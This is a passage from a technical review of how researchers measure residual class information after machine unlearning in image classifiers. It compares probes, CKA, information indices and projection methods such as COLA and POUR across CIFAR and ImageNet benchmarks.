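| Forgotten classes | ResNet from random weights: original | ResNet from random weights: retrained | Pretrained transformer: original | Pretrained transformer: retrained |
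|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.02 | 77.35 | 98.17 | 97.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.90 | 60.94 | 90.08 | 87.82 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.08 | 30.36 | 85.68 | 81.44 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap between the original and retrained models is 35.7 points for the ResNet but only 4.2 for the transformer. The architectures also differ, but the transformer's pretraining on ImageNet is a likely cause of most of this difference. Tiny-ImageNet takes its 200 classes from ImageNet, so the transformer had seen labelled examples of every forgotten class before fine-tuning. ImageNet also includes many kinds of car, ship, dog and frog, which overlap with the classes of CIFAR-10.

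When the gap is this small, the excess over retraining can be close to zero even though a probe recognises the class almost perfectly. On one class of CIFAR-10, the transformer's probe accuracy after random labelling was 98.64%, only 0.93 points above retraining. Dividing this difference by the original network's excess of 0.46 points would give a share of about 200%, but both differences are smaller than the variation between forget classes.

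A small excess in this setting means that unlearning left little more class information than fine-tuning without the class would have, but the encoder may still represent the class. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, likewise recovered much of the supposedly forgotten information from models retrained from pretrained checkpoints. The checkpoint is a suitable starting point for the baseline if the aim is to remove only the influence of the fine-tuning images. If the aim is to remove all the training data for a class, the baseline must be pretrained again without that class, which may be too expensive.

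The same issue affects Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline in a milder form. They describe their retrained models as trained from scratch, but the models started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. That dataset has no airplane or automobile class but includes buses and pickup trucks.

### Choosing classes that make the baseline informative

Transfer also affects which classes are worth testing. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, argue that small experiments judged by output accuracy give a false sense of security. They removed between 100 and 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, then used CKA to compare the features of the unlearned models with those of the original and retrained models.

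Kim and colleagues also tested the encoders on other image datasets with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the k labelled images with the most similar features. This test measures how useful the features are for new tasks, so it can detect both general damage to the encoder and features that unlearning has left intact. They found both problems, as some leading methods badly degraded the features, while others mainly changed the head and left the encoder close to the original.

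Choosing the forget classes at random makes such a comparison less sensitive. If 100 classes are missing but many similar ones remain, the retrained model can learn nearly the same general features as the original. Kim and colleagues therefore propose Top Class-wise Forgetting, which removes the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the dataset used for the nearest-neighbour test. Retraining without these classes should change the features that matter for the test and widen the gap between the original and retrained models, making it easier to see which of the two an unlearned model is closer to.

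## Other ways to measure what remains

Besides training linear probes, researchers have measured how tightly the forget class clusters, how much a more flexible classifier can learn about it, and how closely the features match a retrained network's. These measures can give conflicting results for the same unlearning method because they are sensitive to different changes in the features.

### Class means, prototypes and clusters

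The nearest-mean rule needs no training beyond averaging each class's features, so researchers have no learning rate or penalty to choose. Gao and colleagues applied it to the same models as their probe, with these results for the forgotten classes, in per cent:

| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.99 | 65.00 |
| Retrained | 47.06 | 44.30 |
| Random labelling | 80.25 | 42.72 |
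| SalUn | 93.70 | 39.70 |
| NegGrad+ | 52.00 | 36.78 |
| SCRUB | 55.30 | 53.50 |
| UNSIR | 62.72 | 56.14 |

On CIFAR-10, all five methods score above retraining, including NegGrad+ and SCRUB, which scored below it on the probe. On Tiny-ImageNet, random labelling, SalUn and NegGrad+ score below retraining, although they scored 24 to 28 points above it on the probe.

The Tiny-ImageNet reversal is partly due to the probe on the retrained model, which recognised only 30.36% of the forgotten classes' images. A linear probe could have matched the nearest-mean rule's 44.30%, because that rule is also linear. But training the probe favoured the retained classes, where it reached 65.21% and the nearest-mean rule 59.37%. Over all 200 classes, the probe was more accurate (about 61.7% against 57.9%). Some of the large probe excess on this dataset therefore reflects where training placed the probe's decision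 boundaries.

The nearest-mean rule can also miss a class that is easy to separate. Suppose the forget class forms two clusters, at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and two retained classes are at (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). The forget class's mean is (0, 1). Each forget cluster is 1 unit from that mean but only 0.5 units from a retained class, so the rule gets every forget image wrong, even though the horizontal line at height 0.75 separates the forget class perfectly.

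Prototype tests replace the full class mean with the average of a few images, which makes them more sensitive to scatter. If each of d features has variance σ² within the class, the average of n images misses the true mean by an expected squared distance of dσ²/n. Let D be the distance from the true mean to another class's mean. A new image of the class is closer on average to the prototype than to the other mean only if

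D² > dσ²/n

The required D² is 1,000 times larger with five images than with 5,000. A low prototype score may therefore mean only that five images were too few to locate a scattered class.

The silhouette score measures compactness directly. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its group and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other group. The image's score is

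(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the group's score is the average over its images. As with the nearest-mean rule, a class that splits into two tight clusters can score badly and still be easy to separate.

Le, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DECAF*, proposed a clustering test that needs no labels. They clustered CIFAR-10 features into nine groups and then into ten, and compared the two groupings using the silhouette score and two similar measures. If ten groups fit worse than nine, they conclude that the forget class has dispersed among the others. From nine groups to ten, the silhouette score fell from 0.106 to 0.102 for the retrained model, which they judged safe, and rose from 0.178 to 0.179 after fine-tuning, which they judged unsafe. Such small differences cannot support opposite verdicts without repeated runs. The tenth group could also be half of a retained class rather than the forget class.

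### Similarity to a population of retrained models

CKA compares two networks on the same n images. Let X and Y be the networks' feature matrices, with one row per image, after subtracting the average row from each. The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of images, so it records which images the first network treats as similar. Linear CKA measures how well the two networks' matrices of this kind agree:

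CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and each norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating all of a network's features leaves the inner products unchanged, so CKA can compare networks whose individual features do not correspond.

Yong and colleagues resampled their ten retrained CIFAR-10 models 10,000 times. For each resample, they computed the range of CKA values between pairs of retrained models and checked whether the model under test fell outside it. They called a difference "detected" if the model fell outside the range in at least 95% of resamples, and reported "no signature" if it fell outside in at most 5%. They used an eleventh retrained model as a control.

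They also measured how unlearning moved the average feature vector. For a set of images, the shift is

Δ = average features after the change − average features in the original model

The test takes the cosine of the angle between the shift from unlearning and the shift from retraining. A cosine of 1 means the two shifts have the same direction, and a negative cosine means their directions are partly opposite. The next table gives averages over the ten reference models, with the range for retrained models in the last row.

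| Model | CKA, forget class | CKA, retained classes | Shift cosine, forget class | Shift cosine, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 | – | – |
| Eleventh retrained model | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 0.278 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.443 | 0.750 | 0.884 | −0.281 |
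| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.703 | 0.144 |
| Range for retrained models | 0.777–0.836 | 0.914–0.936 | 0.934–0.960 | 0.439–0.654 |

Yong and colleagues detected a difference from retraining for all five methods on all four measures. The eleventh retrained model showed no such difference on three of the measures. Its result on the fourth, the forget-class cosine, was inconclusive because it fell outside the range in 18% of resamples. Random variation in training therefore does not explain the low CKA values. Training the ten reference models took just under an hour on one A100 GPU, but would take far longer for a large dataset.

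#### What a low CKA means

A low forget-class CKA does not mean that the class is still easy to recognise. SSD and Amnesiac had similar probe accuracies but CKA values of 0.603 and 0.087. SCRUB's probe accuracy was within a percentage point of the retrained model's, yet its CKA was lower than both SSD's and the original model's.

A high CKA does not show that the class is gone, either. CKA subtracts the average feature vector, so computing it on forget-class images alone compares how those images are arranged among themselves and ignores where the class lies relative to the others. The two networks in Yong and colleagues' proof about output tests differ only by a constant vector z on the forget class. Subtracting the average removes z, so CKA between them is exactly 1 on both the forget class and the retained classes, even when a probe can separate the forget class in the second network.

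CKA scores also depend on the layer. In the first three of ResNet-18's four blocks, even the original model scored about 0.9 against a retrained one, so most of the methods differed clearly only in the last block.

#### What the shift shows

The shift test does respond to the class's position, since adding z changes the average. But its cosines on the forget class are high partly because every method starts from the same place. Suppose the class's original mean is μ, and two networks move it to t₁ and t₂, each half as long as μ. If all three vectors are at right angles to one another, the cosine between the two shifts is

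|μ|² / (|μ|² + |t|²) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

where |t| is the common length of t₁ and t₂. The two networks have moved the class to unrelated places, yet the test gives a cosine close to those of several methods in the table.

On the retained classes, SCRUB moved the average feature vector about 4.6 times as far as retraining did, and SSD moved it about 2.6 times as far. Both moved it in a direction partly opposite to that of retraining. This side effect of unlearning was not visible in retain accuracy. It is not evidence of residual class information, because the test does not involve identifying the forget class.

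Cosines between networks are meaningful only if their features correspond. The CIFAR-10 models started from the same CIFAR-100 weights, which probably kept their features roughly aligned. Yong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-100 ResNets from random weights, so the cosines for those networks are harder to interpret.

Yong and colleagues also argue that the remaining mismatch lies mainly along the direction in which retraining moves the forget class, but the evidence that it is specific to this direction is uneven across methods. They projected the features onto that direction and recomputed CKA, which for a single dimension equals the squared correlation between the two networks' values. For the original model, CKA was lower along this direction than along random directions or directions between pairs of retrained models. For SSD, it was close to the median for random directions, and SCRUB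 showed no clear difference from them either.

#### A version for individual records

*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) uses cosine similarity to check whether individual records have been deleted. One measure averages the similarity between each forgotten record's features in the unlearned and retrained models, then subtracts the median similarity for retained records. Zero means the two models' features are as similar for forgotten records as for retained ones. Another measure, which needs no retrained model, takes each forgotten record's similarity to its nearest retained neighbour and ranks it against the same figure for retained records. A forgotten record that blends in with the retained ones should have a rank of about 0.5.

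On ten tabular datasets, the first measure was significantly below zero in 10 of 12 combinations of method and amount of data removed. The gaps were between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and replacing the median with a mean reversed the sign in five combinations. Both targets need adjustment for class unlearning. Retrained CIFAR-10 models agree less with one another on the missing class than on the retained ones, so even a retrained model could fail the first test. Its features for the missing class may also be distinguishable from those of the retained images.

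### The information difference index

Jeon and colleagues measure how much a network's features reveal about a binary label Y, which is 1 for forget-class images and 0 for all others. They estimate I(Z; Y), the Shannon mutual information between the features Z and the label. The mutual information cannot exceed H(Y), the uncertainty about the label when the features are unknown. H(Y) is about 0.47 bits if one image in ten belongs to the forget class.

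To estimate the information at layer ℓ, they retrain the later encoder layers from scratch, as in their nonlinear probe, but as a function f that turns features into a short vector. They also train one vector g(y) for each of the two labels. For a batch of K images, training maximises the InfoNCE objective:

(1/K) Σ_k log [ exp(f(z_k) · g(y_k)) / ((1/K) Σ_j exp(f(z_k) · g(y_j))) ]

This is high when each image's vector matches its own label better than the labels of the batch as a whole. Its maximum gives the estimate of I(Z; Y). Jeon and colleagues then add up the differences from retraining over the layers and divide by the same sum for the original model:

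index = Σ_ℓ [I_ℓ(unlearned) − I_ℓ(retrained)] / Σ_ℓ [I_ℓ(original) − I_ℓ(retrained)]

The index is 0 for the retrained model and 1 for the original. Suppose the estimates at two layers are 0.45 and 0.44 bits for the original model, 0.40 and 0.29 for the retrained one, and 0.42 and 0.37 for an unlearned one. Summed over both layers, the unlearned model is 0.10 bits above the retrained one and the original is 0.20 above it, so the index is 0.5. The index is scaled in the same way as the share remaining in probe accuracy, but it uses information instead of accuracy. Jeon and colleagues use only the last two blocks of ResNet-18 and the last three of ResNet-50, because the original and retrained models barely differ in earlier ones.

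| Method | CIFAR-10, one class, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, five classes, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| EU-5 | 0.528 | 0.183 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | −0.051 |

The CIFAR-10 results broadly agree with those of Gao and colleagues, who used probes and also found the most residual class information after SalUn and random labelling, and little or no excess after SCRUB. The ranking of methods changes on ImageNet-1K, so a method's index on one dataset poorly predicts its index on another.

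An index near zero can also come from a damaged network. On ImageNet-1K, EU-10 scored −0.051, but its test accuracy was 65.78%, compared with 75.88% for retraining. A network with random weights scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10. Jeon and colleagues warn against using the index without checking accuracy on the retained classes.

In practice, the estimate is closer to usable information, as Xu and colleagues defined it, because it depends on what f can learn. If an encoder never gives two photographs in the dataset exactly the same features, the features determine each photograph's label, and the true information equals H(Y) for every model. The index is therefore close to a nonlinear probe scored by log loss instead of accuracy, and its value can also depend on the learning rate and training time.

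The published error figures, such as ±0.008 for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, come from repeating each unlearning method five times. They do not show how much the index would change with a different retrained model, whose index is zero by definition.

Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference when retraining is impossible. This substitution preserves the methods' ranking as long as the original model contains more information than the reference, because it subtracts the same amount from every numerator and divides by the same positive number. But it moves the zero point, so with EU-10 as the reference, SCRUB's index on CIFAR-10 rises from −0.056 to 0.217.

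### Restoring the class with a sparse autoencoder

*Suppression or Deletion* tests whether adding class-specific features inside an unlearned model makes it recognise the class again. The researchers used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They unlearned the bird class from the CIFAR-10 model and the gas pump class from the ImageNette model.

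They find the features to add with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Individual entries often correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers choose entries for a class in four steps:

1. Record the entries' values on patches of many images at one layer of the transformer.
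2. Discard entries that are always or never active.
3. Compute how often an active entry indicates the class (precision) and how often the class activates the entry (recall).
4. Keep the entries with the highest F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This gave 20 entries for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNette. Removing them from the original model lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points, depending on the layer and dataset, and changed accuracy on the other classes by about half a point at most. The selected entries therefore matter specifically for the class in the original model.

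To test an unlearned model, the researchers run the same image through it and the original, match the entries of the two models, and change each selected entry j to

ĥ_j = h_j(unlearned) + α [h_j(original) − h_j(unlearned)]

with α = 10. They then reconstruct the activation vector and pass it through the unlearned model's remaining layers. They interpret a large rise in forget accuracy as evidence that unlearning suppressed the class without deleting it.

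The table shows forget accuracy, in per cent, before the change and the highest value after the change at any of the three layers tested (8, 9 and 10). AdvNegGrad is related to NegGrad+.

| Method | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | ImageNette: before | ImageNette: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from pretrained weights | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 46.9 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 84.7 |
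| AdvNegGrad | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sparse weights | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 38.6 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 82.3 |

*Suppression or Deletion* concludes that most of the methods only suppress the class, while EU-K deletes it. The formula for the intervention gives reason to doubt both conclusions.

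#### What the intervention adds

With α = 10, the formula simplifies to 10 h_j(original) − 9 h_j(unlearned), so the intervention adds most to the entries that unlearning reduced most. Suppose an entry is 2 in the original model. The new value is 2 if unlearning left the entry unchanged, 11 if unlearning halved it to 1, and 20 if unlearning reduced it to 0.

Head-only unlearning leaves every entry unchanged, so the intervention has no effect and forget accuracy stays at zero. The test would count this as deletion, even though the encoder is identical to the original.

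The same problem may explain EU-K's 0%. If EU-K freezes the tested layers, their activations match the original model's and the researchers have added nothing. Jeon and colleagues' index for EU-5 on a similar transformer for CIFAR-10 was 0.901, close to the original model's 1. The two studies may have retrained different numbers of layers, but that result makes it unlikely that the 0% means EU-K deleted the class information.

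A high restored accuracy is also ambiguous, because the class features come from the original model. It shows that the unlearned model's later layers can turn those features into the class's label when they are strong enough, but the earlier layers may no longer produce them from a photograph. To test whether they do, one could amplify the class entries that the unlearned model computes, without adding anything from the original.

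The retrained model's result is the most puzzling. Its restored accuracy on birds was 95.7%, 99.6% and 99.4% at the three layers. The researchers attribute this to features left from pretraining. That is plausible for the encoder, since ImageNet-21K contains many birds, but less so for the head, which had never trained on an image labeled "bird".

The size of the change may also explain the result. When a class is absent, training on each retained image pushes the missing class's weight vector away from that image's features. An activation far from all the retained classes may therefore score highest for the missing class by default. Subtracting nine times the unlearned model's own values could produce such an activation. Repeating the test with α = 1, or with features of an unrelated object, would help distinguish between these explanations.

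The researchers themselves caution that sparse autoencoders can extract features even from randomly initialised networks, and that their settings affect which features they find.

### SCRUB under each measure

SCRUB's results vary more between measures than those of most other methods. The table compares SCRUB with retraining after removing one CIFAR-10 class. The last row is from the pretrained transformer, and the others are from ResNet-18.

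| Measure | What it tests | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Yong and colleagues) | Can a linear classifier learn the class from labelled images? | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| Nearest mean (Gao and colleagues) | Are images of the class closest to their own average? | 55.3% | 47.1% |
| Information difference index (Jeon and colleagues) | How well can retrained later layers tell the class from the rest? | −0.056 | 0 |
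| Forget-class CKA (Yong and colleagues) | Are images of the class arranged among themselves as in retrained models? | 0.517 | 0.800 |
| Restoration (*Suppression or Deletion*) | Do later layers output the class when given the original model's features? | 100% | 95.7–99.6% |

The probe and the information index suggest that SCRUB leaves about as much class information as retraining does, but CKA shows that the two methods produce different features. Yong and colleagues measured both probe accuracy and CKA in the same setting, so differences between studies cannot explain the contrast.

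These results are compatible. For example, a retrained network might arrange photographs of airplanes mainly by background colour, while SCRUB's network might arrange them mainly by the airplane's size. The class might be equally hard for a probe to pick out in both networks. CKA would still be low, because two photographs that are close together in one network could be far apart in the other. SCRUB's objective does not favour the arrangement that retraining would produce.

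In this experiment, SCRUB does about as well as retraining at stopping someone from recovering the class, but it fails if the unlearned model must be indistinguishable from a retrained one.

In other settings, SCRUB's information index, like its probe accuracy, does not stay close to that of a retrained model. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the index rose to 0.374 when they removed two CIFAR-10 classes and to 0.997 when they removed 20 CIFAR-100 classes. In the latter case, SCRUB's features contained about as much information about the forgotten classes as the original model's did. On a pretrained transformer with one CIFAR-10 class removed, the index was 0.907. In Yong and colleagues' experiments, SCRUB failed even the output test on larger problems, where its forget accuracy was 26.50% on Tiny-ImageNet and 67.77% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50.

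## Methods that remove the class from the features

Some unlearning methods act on the features directly, either by training the encoder with a different objective or by removing chosen directions from the feature space. Knowing exactly when a linear probe must fail helps in judging these methods.

### When a linear probe has nothing to use

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) studied how to erase concepts such as gender from a language model's features. They proved that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean feature vector. A constant guess ignores the features and gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data. The theorem covers cross-entropy and other convex losses.

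The argument is short for a probe that separates the forget class from the rest. Let π be the forget class's share of the data, let y be 1 for its images and 0 for all others, and let v be the probe's weight vector. With v = 0, the best the probe can do is to predict π for every image. The derivative of its average cross-entropy loss with respect to v is then the average of (π − y)h, which equals

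π × (mean of all features − mean of the forget class's features)

The derivative is zero exactly when the two means agree. The loss is convex, so a zero derivative means that no other v gives a lower loss. If the means differ, a small step against the derivative lowers the loss.

Class unlearning cannot meet this condition for all ten classes, because a linear head could then not distinguish the retained classes. It can only move the forget class's mean to the average of the retained features. A probe trained to separate the forget class from the rest then fails, but a probe trained on all the classes may still identify the forget class, as in the earlier example where it lies midway between two retained ones.

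Even when the class means are equal, nonlinear probes can use differences in spread or shape. A linear rule can sometimes beat chance too, because the theorem concerns loss, not accuracy. Suppose the feature is 1 for two-thirds of the forget class and −2 for the rest, while an equally common retained class has −1 for two-thirds of its images and 2 for the rest. Both means are 0, so the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy is a constant, but classifying by sign labels two-thirds of the images correctly. For every probe to fail, the forget class's features must have the same distribution as the retained features taken together.

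Even retrained models do not meet the two-way condition, since two-way probes on their features score well above chance. A method that met the condition would hide the class from such probes more thoroughly than retraining does.

### Tying the head to the class means

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent the head from hiding the class on its own. Their class-mean classifier has no freely trained head. It computes each class's weight vector from the features:

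w_k = (μ_k − μ̄) / |μ_k − μ̄|

where μ_k is the mean of class k and μ̄ is the average of the class means. The procedure wraps around an existing unlearning method:

1. Compute the class means, including the forget class's, and build the head from them.
2. Freeze the head and train the encoder for one epoch with the chosen unlearning loss.
3. Recompute the means, rebuild the head and repeat.

With an ordinary head, unlearning can reduce forget accuracy by turning w_f away from the forget class's features, but here the rebuilding step undoes that. If the encoder moves the whole cluster to a new position during an epoch, rebuilding realigns w_f with it and the model recognises the class again. Forget accuracy stays low only if the forget images' features scatter or overlap with those of retained classes, which usually makes the forget images harder for a probe to identify as well. The procedure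 needs both the forget and the retained images, and each rebuild takes one extra pass through the data.

The next table gives results for one CIFAR-10 class, in per cent. The retrained model had a probe accuracy of 77.35% and a retain accuracy of 94.74%.

| Method | Probe accuracy, ordinary head | Probe accuracy, class-mean head | Forget accuracy, class-mean head | Retain accuracy, class-mean head |
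|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 | 94.27 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 | 94.33 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 | 91.87 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 | 92.51 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 | 91.79 |

Once the head could no longer change on its own, random labelling and SalUn barely worked, since the models still recognised about four in five forget-class images. This supports the view that these methods had depended on the head. Gao and colleagues write that the class-mean versions consistently have lower probe accuracy than retraining, but in this table random labelling and SalUn score 7 to 8 points higher than retraining. When the researchers removed 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, every class-mean version except UNSIR's had higher probe accuracy than the retrained model.

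Part of the improvement may also come from stronger training. On CIFAR-10, the class-mean version used a learning rate 20 times higher than the ordinary version for random labelling and 50 times higher for SCRUB. Only NegGrad+ and UNSIR used the same learning rate and number of epochs in both versions. The class-mean head barely changed NegGrad+'s probe accuracy but lowered UNSIR's by 54 points.

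UNSIR therefore gives the best evidence for the approach. It fell below retraining in all six of the researchers' settings, three of which appear here:

| Classes removed | Probe accuracy: UNSIR, class-mean head | Probe accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: UNSIR, class-mean head | Retain accuracy: UNSIR, class-mean head | Retain accuracy: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 31.16 | 77.35 | 12.91 | 91.79 | 94.74 |
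| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 20.98 | 60.94 | 9.16 | 72.61 | 76.50 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 23.02 | 30.36 | 14.44 | 61.34 | 66.38 |

The CIFAR-10 score is low because the classes were harder to separate after UNSIR, not because the probe's boundary shifted. Averaged over all ten classes, probe accuracy was about 85.6% after UNSIR and 89.2% after retraining. Retain accuracy was also 3 to 5 points lower than after retraining, and the model still classified about one in ten images of the forgotten class correctly.

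The leftover forget accuracy seems avoidable, because the model's owner could delete the forget class's row from the head after unlearning. This would bring forget accuracy to zero without lowering retain accuracy. The loss of retain accuracy is harder to avoid because it comes from changes to the encoder.

Gao and colleagues also applied class-mean heads to their pretrained vision transformer. After they removed ten CIFAR-100 classes by random labelling, probe accuracy was 41.10% on those classes, compared with 87.82% for the retrained transformer, and about 4 points below the retrained transformer's on the retained classes. But a probe can understate what remains. For a single CIFAR-100 class, the probe recognised 24.60% of the images, while the nearest-mean rule and the model's own head both recognised 55.20%. The nearest-mean rule is also linear, so the features allowed a linear classifier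 more than twice as accurate on this class as the probe.

### Tightening the retained clusters

Jeon and colleagues designed a method called COLA (collapse and align), which uses only the retained images. In its collapse phase, COLA trains the encoder with a supervised contrastive loss. For image i with feature vector z_i, the loss is

−(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

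P(i) contains the other images in the batch that have the same class as image i, and the denominator sums over every image in the batch except i. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when an image is much more similar to images of its own class than to images of other classes.

For example, take a batch of two trucks and two ships with τ = 0.5. If a truck's inner product is 0.8 with the other truck and 0.2 with each ship, its loss is about 0.47. If training lowers the inner products with the ships to −0.8, the loss falls to about 0.08.

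The align phase then replaces the old head, including its weights for the forget class, with a randomly initialised one and trains the whole network on the retained images using ordinary cross-entropy.

No loss term in either phase involves the forget images. Jeon and colleagues expect these images to end up inside the retained clusters as the clusters tighten, because training no longer pushes the encoder to keep the class separate. This is a plausible side effect of training, but the loss does not enforce it.

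The researchers measured the result with their information difference index, on which 0 matches retraining and 1 matches the original model:

| Setting | Index: COLA | Index: fine-tuning on retained data | Test accuracy: COLA | Test accuracy: retrained | Minutes: COLA | Minutes: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class, ResNet-18 | 0.010 | 0.671 | 95.36 | 95.64 | 4.91 | 154.56 |
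| ImageNet-1K, 5 classes, ResNet-50 | 0.040 | 0.102 | 76.15 | 75.88 | 171.44 | 2,661.90 |

COLA therefore came close to retraining on this measure with almost no loss of accuracy, and it took 3% to 6% of the time retraining took. In the test that trained a new head on 2% of the data, recovery of the class from COLA's encoder was also low, similar to recovery from the retrained encoder.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the contrastive loss. Jeon and colleagues also tested other reference models for their index, including one fine-tuned on the retained data at five times the usual learning rate. We can calculate this model's own index from the scores other methods received relative to it. It was about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, almost as low as COLA's, and about 0.25 on CIFAR-100, where COLA scored −0.038. Plain fine-tuning with a high learning rate may therefore have been enough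 on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, although the researchers do not report how this affected the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, COLA has a clear advantage.

### Projecting out one direction

Projection methods subtract part of each feature vector and need little or no training. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, derived such a method from the geometry of neural collapse. For forget class f, they define

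P = I − w_f w_fᵀ / |w_f|²

and replace every feature vector h with Ph. This removes the component of h along w_f and leaves the rest unchanged. The closed-form version, POUR-P, inserts P between the encoder and the head. It needs no images, since the model already contains w_f. If only an encoder is available, the average feature vector of the forget images can replace w_f.

In the fully collapsed ten-class network from earlier sections, the projection sends the forget class's mean μ_f to the origin and each retained mean μ_i to μ_i + μ_f/9. This does not change the distances between the retained means. After rescaling to length 1, any two of them have an inner product of −1/8, so they form a nine-class simplex.

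The model also stops predicting the forget class. The forget class's score, w_f · Ph, is zero for every image. The ten weight vectors sum to zero, so the nine retained scores also sum to zero. Unless all nine are zero, at least one is positive and therefore higher than the forget class's score.

#### The optimality claim

Le and colleagues define success as a small difference between the feature distributions of the unlearned and retrained models, and they prove a theorem that POUR-P is optimal by this standard. The theorem assumes that:

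- the original model has reached neural collapse;
- all classes are equally common;
- the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction;
- this spread is small compared with the distances between class means.

Under these assumptions, the projected features of the retained classes match those of the retrained model up to rotation and scale. A classifier applied to these features makes as few errors as possible. The forget class's features shrink to the origin, where the model gives every retained class the same probability.

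The claim about retained classes follows from the geometry, but it is harder to accept that the claim about the forget class matches what retraining produces. The retrained CIFAR-10 models described earlier labelled most automobiles as trucks, so their automobile features cannot all lie at a point where every retained class is equally likely.

Moving the class to the origin also doesn't hide it from every linear probe. In the collapsed network, the average of the retained features is also at the origin after projection, so the two-way condition from *LEACE* holds and a forget-versus-rest probe fails. But the forget class is still a separate cluster, only a third closer to each retained class than before, and a ten-class probe with bias terms can separate all ten clusters without error. This is consistent with the 83.38% probe accuracy that Yong and colleagues measured after POUR-P.

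Le and colleagues show that the average angle between the head's weight vectors is almost exactly the ideal one, as evidence that their networks had collapsed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training with weight decay drives the sum of the weight vectors towards zero, and any ten vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of −1/9, however uneven the individual angles are. The spread of the angles is more informative than their average.

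#### Training the encoder to imitate the projection

POUR-P leaves the encoder's weights as they were. The second version, POUR-D, fine-tunes a copy of the encoder on the forget images so that its own output matches the projected features. With θ for the original encoder and θ_s for the copy, the loss for an image x is

|θ_s(x) − Pθ(x)|²

Le and colleagues measured the CKA similarity between the unlearned model and a retrained model, once on forget images and once on retained images. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two values and equals 1 for a perfect match. Each experiment removed one class from a ResNet-18, and accuracies in the table are percentages.

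| Model | CIFAR-10: retain accuracy | CIFAR-10: forget accuracy | CIFAR-10: score | CIFAR-100: retain accuracy | CIFAR-100: forget accuracy | CIFAR-100: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.47 | 95.03 | 0.42 | 77.69 | 92.00 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 93.96 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 76.32 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Random labelling, forget data only | 87.42 | 23.20 | 0.37 | 61.98 | 11.00 | 0.46 |
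| POUR-P | 94.97 | 0.00 | – | 77.65 | 0.00 | – |
| POUR-D | 92.86 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 73.44 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

POUR-D had the highest score among the methods that use only forget images. But its features were only slightly closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were on CIFAR-10, and slightly farther away on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning on retained data did much better on CIFAR-10. The probe results of Yong and colleagues also show a gap, with POUR-D 25 points above the retrained model.

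The projection also works on models without a trained classification head. Le and colleagues applied it to CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, by removing the direction of a class's text description from the image features. Accuracy on goldfish fell from 94% to 14% and on bison from 100% to 6%, while average accuracy on the other ImageNet classes rose slightly. These accuracies measure only the model's outputs, so they do not show whether a probe could still detect either class in the features.

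### Projecting out several directions

Lee, Park and colleagues, in *ESC*, let the forget images determine which directions to remove. Their Erasing Space Concept (ESC) has four steps:

1. Pass the forget images through the encoder and collect their feature vectors as the columns of a matrix Z.
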